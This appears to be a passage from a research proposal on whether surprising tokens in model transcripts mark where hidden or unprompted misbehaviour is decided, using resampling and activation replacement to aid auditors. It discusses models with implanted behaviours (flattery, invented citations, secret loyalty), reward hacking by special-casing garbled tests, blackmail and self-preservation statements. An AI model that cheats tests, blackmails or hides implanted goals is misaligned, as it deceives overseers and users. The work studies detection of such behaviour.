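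Plotting C(k) for every k gives a concentration curve. Squaring the changes keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. It also provides a check, because the effects add up on average to V(1 − V), where V is the chance of the behaviour at the start. Zhao and colleagues' forking values have the same average total, but each one averages over the tokens a model might write, while eₜ depends on the token it did write.

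Suppose a coding model writes "The test looks wrong, so I will special-case", which is ten tokens if the comma and "-case" count separately. These invented figures show how its chance of cheating might change, with the most surprising tokens first:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Chance of cheating, before and after | Effect | Share of effect found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| looks | 10% | 2.30 | 40%, 40% | 0 | 0% |
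| special | 25% | 1.39 | 70%, 100% | 0.09 | 64% |
| will | 30% | 1.20 | 70%, 70% | 0 | 64% |
| wrong | 40% | 0.92 | 40%, 60% | 0.04 | 93% |
| so | 50% | 0.69 | 60%, 70% | 0.01 | 100% |
| The | 60% | 0.51 | 40%, 40% | 0 | 100% |
| , | 70% | 0.36 | 60%, 60% | 0 | 100% |
| test | 80% | 0.22 | 40%, 40% | 0 | 100% |
| I | 95% | 0.05 | 70%, 70% | 0 | 100% |
| -case | 99% | 0.01 | 100%, 100% | 0 | 100% |

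An auditor who read only the 10% of tokens that were hardest to predict would find none of the effect. "Looks" ranks that high because the model could just as well have written "seems". The top 20% of tokens contains 64% of the effect, and the top half contains all of it. For real transcripts, the main result would be C(5), the share of the effect in the top 5% of tokens, which would average 5% if tokens were selected at random.

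### Models and transcripts

The study needs some models whose hidden behaviour is known. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a secret political loyalty. It also includes versions of Qwen 3 14B, which a small team could run more easily.

Half of the Llama versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and the other half from documents that describe it. If surprisal works only on the models trained on documents, it probably fails once a model has been trained on examples of a behaviour.

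Implanted behaviours may differ from those that arise by themselves, so the study also needs unprompted misbehaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on programming tasks, many with tests deliberately garbled so that the model could pass them only by cheating. The model cheated successfully in 42. Another model labelled each sentence as cheating or not, and its labels agreed fairly well with human labels (F1 of 0.784). As a further check, the study could use MALT, a collection of agent transcripts described in *RH-Detect* (2026) that includes both natural and prompted misbehaviour.

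Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues have already resampled refusal, prompt injection, sycophancy and three other behaviours in four reasoning models, and released the data with *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026). Depending on the model and behaviour, 23 to 88% of prompts led to different outcomes on different tries. The experiment could start by computing surprisal for these transcripts, which takes one pass of the model per transcript.

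That pilot would be rough because the data contain only ten continuations per sentence. In one example, a model complied with a request 70% of the time after a sentence beginning with "Okay" and 40% of the time after a similar one beginning with "Alright". With ten continuations each, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

The full study could cover eight behaviours, four implanted and four unprompted, with 20 transcripts of each. The team would use two behaviours to choose the settings and the other six for the test. They would mostly pick prompts that produce the behaviour 25 to 75% of the time, since a prompt that produces it 1% of the time has an average total effect of only about 0.01.

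### Resampling a token

To measure a token's effect by resampling, the team would generate 100 continuations that keep the token and 100 that start with a different one, drawn from the model's other options. If the token had probability p, and B′ is the chance of the behaviour after a different token, then Bₜ₋₁ = pBₜ + (1 − p)B′, so:

Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁ = (1 − p)(Bₜ − B′)

Using the formula above is much more precise than estimating Bₜ₋₁ and Bₜ separately, because the factor 1 − p makes the error tiny at predictable tokens. Suppose the true chance stayed at 50% through 1,000 tokens, and no token had any effect. Separate estimates from 100 continuations would still differ by chance, and their squared differences would add up to about 5. The real total averages only 0.25 when V is 50%, so the noise would hide it.

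The error is still too large at uncertain tokens. A token with a probability of 50% would add a false effect of about 0.00125, so 200 such tokens would add as much as the real total. The team can remove this bias by splitting the continuations into two halves, estimating the change from each, and multiplying the two estimates instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel out on average.

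Resampling can still underestimate an effect if the model generates the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the content of a sentence no longer appeared in the rest of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, while plans were harder to remove.

### Replacing an activation

Resampling changes the text, so it can miss information that the model stores at a predictable token. To test for such information, the team would change the activation at that token and keep the text the same.

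For reward hacking, the experiment would run the model twice on the same task, once with the original test and once with a garbled test of the same length, each followed by the same partial transcript. It would copy the activation at one position from the original-test run into the garbled-test run, let the model continue, and measure how much less often it cheated. For an implanted behaviour, the copied activation could come from the same model without the implant. The squared change in the chance of the behaviour would replace eₜ in the curve.

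The two methods can disagree for several reasons:

- **Predictable tokens:** resampling has little effect there, but the activation may hold a plan.
- **Copies:** if several positions hold the same information, replacing one may change nothing.
- **Early decisions:** if the model settled on an action before it started writing, as Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes suggest for some tool calls, resampling has little left to change. Replacing an activation in the prompt might still change the action.
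- **Unnatural changes:** a copied activation may not fit its new context, and the model may ignore it or produce nonsense.

The last problem has appeared in experiments that change text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, they had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated in that context worked much better, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Deleting tokens carries a similar risk. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) removed each token of a question in turn and ran GPT-5.2 100 times per deletion. Removing some seemingly unimportant tokens reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, perhaps partly because the question no longer read normally.

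Existing comparisons suggest that disagreement will be common. Bogdan and colleagues measured each sentence's influence on later ones by resampling and by blocking attention to it, and the average rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.20. The correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, compared resampling with steering in a small Llama model. In one problem, the model was easier to steer towards an answer while that answer was still likely (correlation 0.57), and steering almost stopped working once the model wrote the deciding word. They also steered every later token, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of steering at one position.

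### Two positions and two models

Each activation is computed at one token and used to predict the next, so the team could replace each activation once and plot the results as two curves. The first would rank activations by the surprisal of the token just read, and the second by the surprisal of the next token. If the second curve is steeper, auditors should read the activation just before a surprising token.

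Replacing the activation before a token may have an effect only because it changes that token. To check, the team would repeat the replacement with that token held fixed. Any remaining effect must come from information that passes from the replaced activation to later positions.

The team would also compute surprisal under a reference model. A model that has learned to invent citations might give the first word of a fake one a probability of 90% (a surprisal of 0.11 nats), while the same model without the implanted behaviour might give it 0.1% (6.9 nats). Ranking by the difference would put that word near the top, whereas ranking by the model's own surprisal would put it near the bottom. For unprompted behaviour, the team would have no such clean reference and would have to use an earlier version of the model or a different one.

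All sampling should use a temperature of 1, as Kortukov and colleagues did. Macar and colleagues used 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which would distort the comparison with surprisal.

### Synonyms and near-certain text

Synonyms could fill the top 5% with choices of wording and make surprisal look worse than it is. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) shows that such words are common even among tokens that respond to information about the answer. Researchers gave a model extra information about the answers to mathematics problems and measured how this changed the probability of each token in 400 solutions. The largest changes were mostly at words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore". Many of the same words appeared among both the increases and the decreases.

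One remedy is to measure the surprisal of meanings. The team would generate short continuations from just before each token, group them by meaning, and take the negative logarithm of the share that mean the same as the original text. "Big" and "large" would fall into one group, so the choice between them would not count as surprising.

Near-certain text has the opposite effect and makes surprisal look better. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tokens each have a probability of at least 99%. Each can change the chance of the behaviour by only about one percentage point, so the squares of their changes add up to at most 0.05. If the total for all 1,000 tokens is 0.25, the more surprising half must account for at least 80% of it, whether or not the hypothesis is true. A resampling curve that beats random selection is therefore weak evidence. Activation replacement has no such limit, so it is the harder and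 more informative test.

### Controls

| Control | What the team would do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Compare tokens equally far through their transcripts | Early tokens are both more surprising and more influential |
| Chat structure | Compare tokens within the same message | Surprisal only identifies the right message |
| Word class | Compare nouns with nouns, connecting words with connecting words, and so on | Surprisal only picks out certain kinds of word |
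| Frequency | Compare words that are equally common in general text | Rare words explain the result |
| Shuffled layers | Copy activations into the wrong layers, rescaled to the usual length | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| Untrained networks | Rank the same tokens using a copy of the model with random weights | The result comes from the architecture or the way text splits into tokens |
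| Held-out transcripts | Choose layers and settings on some transcripts and test on others | The settings fit only the transcripts used to choose them |
| Held-out behaviours | Choose settings on two behaviours and test on six | The rule works only for the threats used to design it |
| Harmless outcome | Repeat the analysis for a neutral choice, such as which kind of loop a program uses | Surprisal is specific to misbehaviour, when it may mark any open choice |

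Some of these have precedents. Riccio and Maturo used five random orders of the layers and took the median result, so that no single order could determine the outcome. Torrielli and colleagues showed why rankings should be made within each transcript. A signal based on disagreement between attention heads had mostly distinguished between roles in the conversation. Its AUROC was 0.717 when they pooled all of Gemma-3-27B's positions on Liars' Bench, but only 0.510 when they averaged over transcripts.

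The team should also count each prompt as one observation, since positions in the same transcript are not independent. Ma and Rui did this with pairs of prompts in their rhyme experiment. Their most effective replacement worked between 40% and 90% of the time depending on the pair, so adding prompts would probably help more than adding continuations of each prompt.

### Deciding in advance what would count

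Before collecting data, the team would set two thresholds. The top 5% of positions by surprisal should contain at least 25% of the effect, five times their share of the text. Adding surprisal to a rule based on position and chat structure should also raise the share of the effect that the rule captures by at least 10 percentage points. These numbers are judgement calls, but setting them early stops the team from choosing thresholds that suit the results.

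A behaviour would support the hypothesis if the 95% intervals for both quantities were entirely above their thresholds. It would count against the hypothesis if either interval were entirely below. Otherwise it would be undecided. Over the six test behaviours:

- **Supported:** at least five support the hypothesis.
- **Refuted:** at least five count against it.
- **True for some behaviours only:** at least two support it and at least two count against it, and new transcripts give the same split.
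- **Unresolved:** anything else.

The team would apply these rules separately to resampling and to activation replacement. If surprisal passed only with resampling, surprising tokens would be good places to look for what a model might have done differently, but poor places to read its activations.

The results seem quite likely to differ between behaviours. In the blackmail scenario, particular planning sentences had a large influence. But Macar and colleagues also studied multiple-choice questions where a hint pushed the model towards a wrong answer without appearing in its reasoning. The hint's influence usually built up gradually over the text, with no single decisive sentence. A behaviour like that would have a much flatter curve.

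Even a position with a large effect may not help an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools for finding hidden behaviours, and some tools that surfaced accurate evidence did not improve its success rate. If surprisal passes, the team should give one investigator explanations from surprising positions and another the same number of explanations from positions chosen by chat structure, then compare how many behaviours each identifies.

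### How many generations one transcript needs

In a transcript of 1,000 tokens, the most surprising 5% is 50 tokens. The team would resample all 50, plus 50 chosen at random from the other 950, so each random token would represent 19. For activation replacement, the team would use the 50 positions where the model takes the most surprising tokens as input, the 50 where it predicts them, and 50 random positions. For each position, the team would need 100 continuations with and without the replacement, both when the model generates the next token and when the team holds it fixed.

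| Measurement | Positions | Continuations per position | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Activation replacement | 150 | 400 | 60,000 |
| Total | | | 80,000 |

A continuation would average about 500 tokens, so one transcript would take 40 million tokens. Bigelow and colleagues paid about $2 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. At that price, one transcript would cost $80 and all 160 would cost $12,800, excluding judging the outcomes and running the controls.

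Resampling every token of an 80,000-token agent transcript in this way would take 16 million generations and about 640 billion tokens, so long transcripts need a shortcut. For reward hacking, the team could study only the 1,000 tokens before the model edits its code and stop each continuation at the next edit. The reward-hacking transcripts already have labels for edits that cheat. Studying only these tokens would miss decisions the model made much earlier, so the team should also resample a few complete transcripts sentence by sentence.
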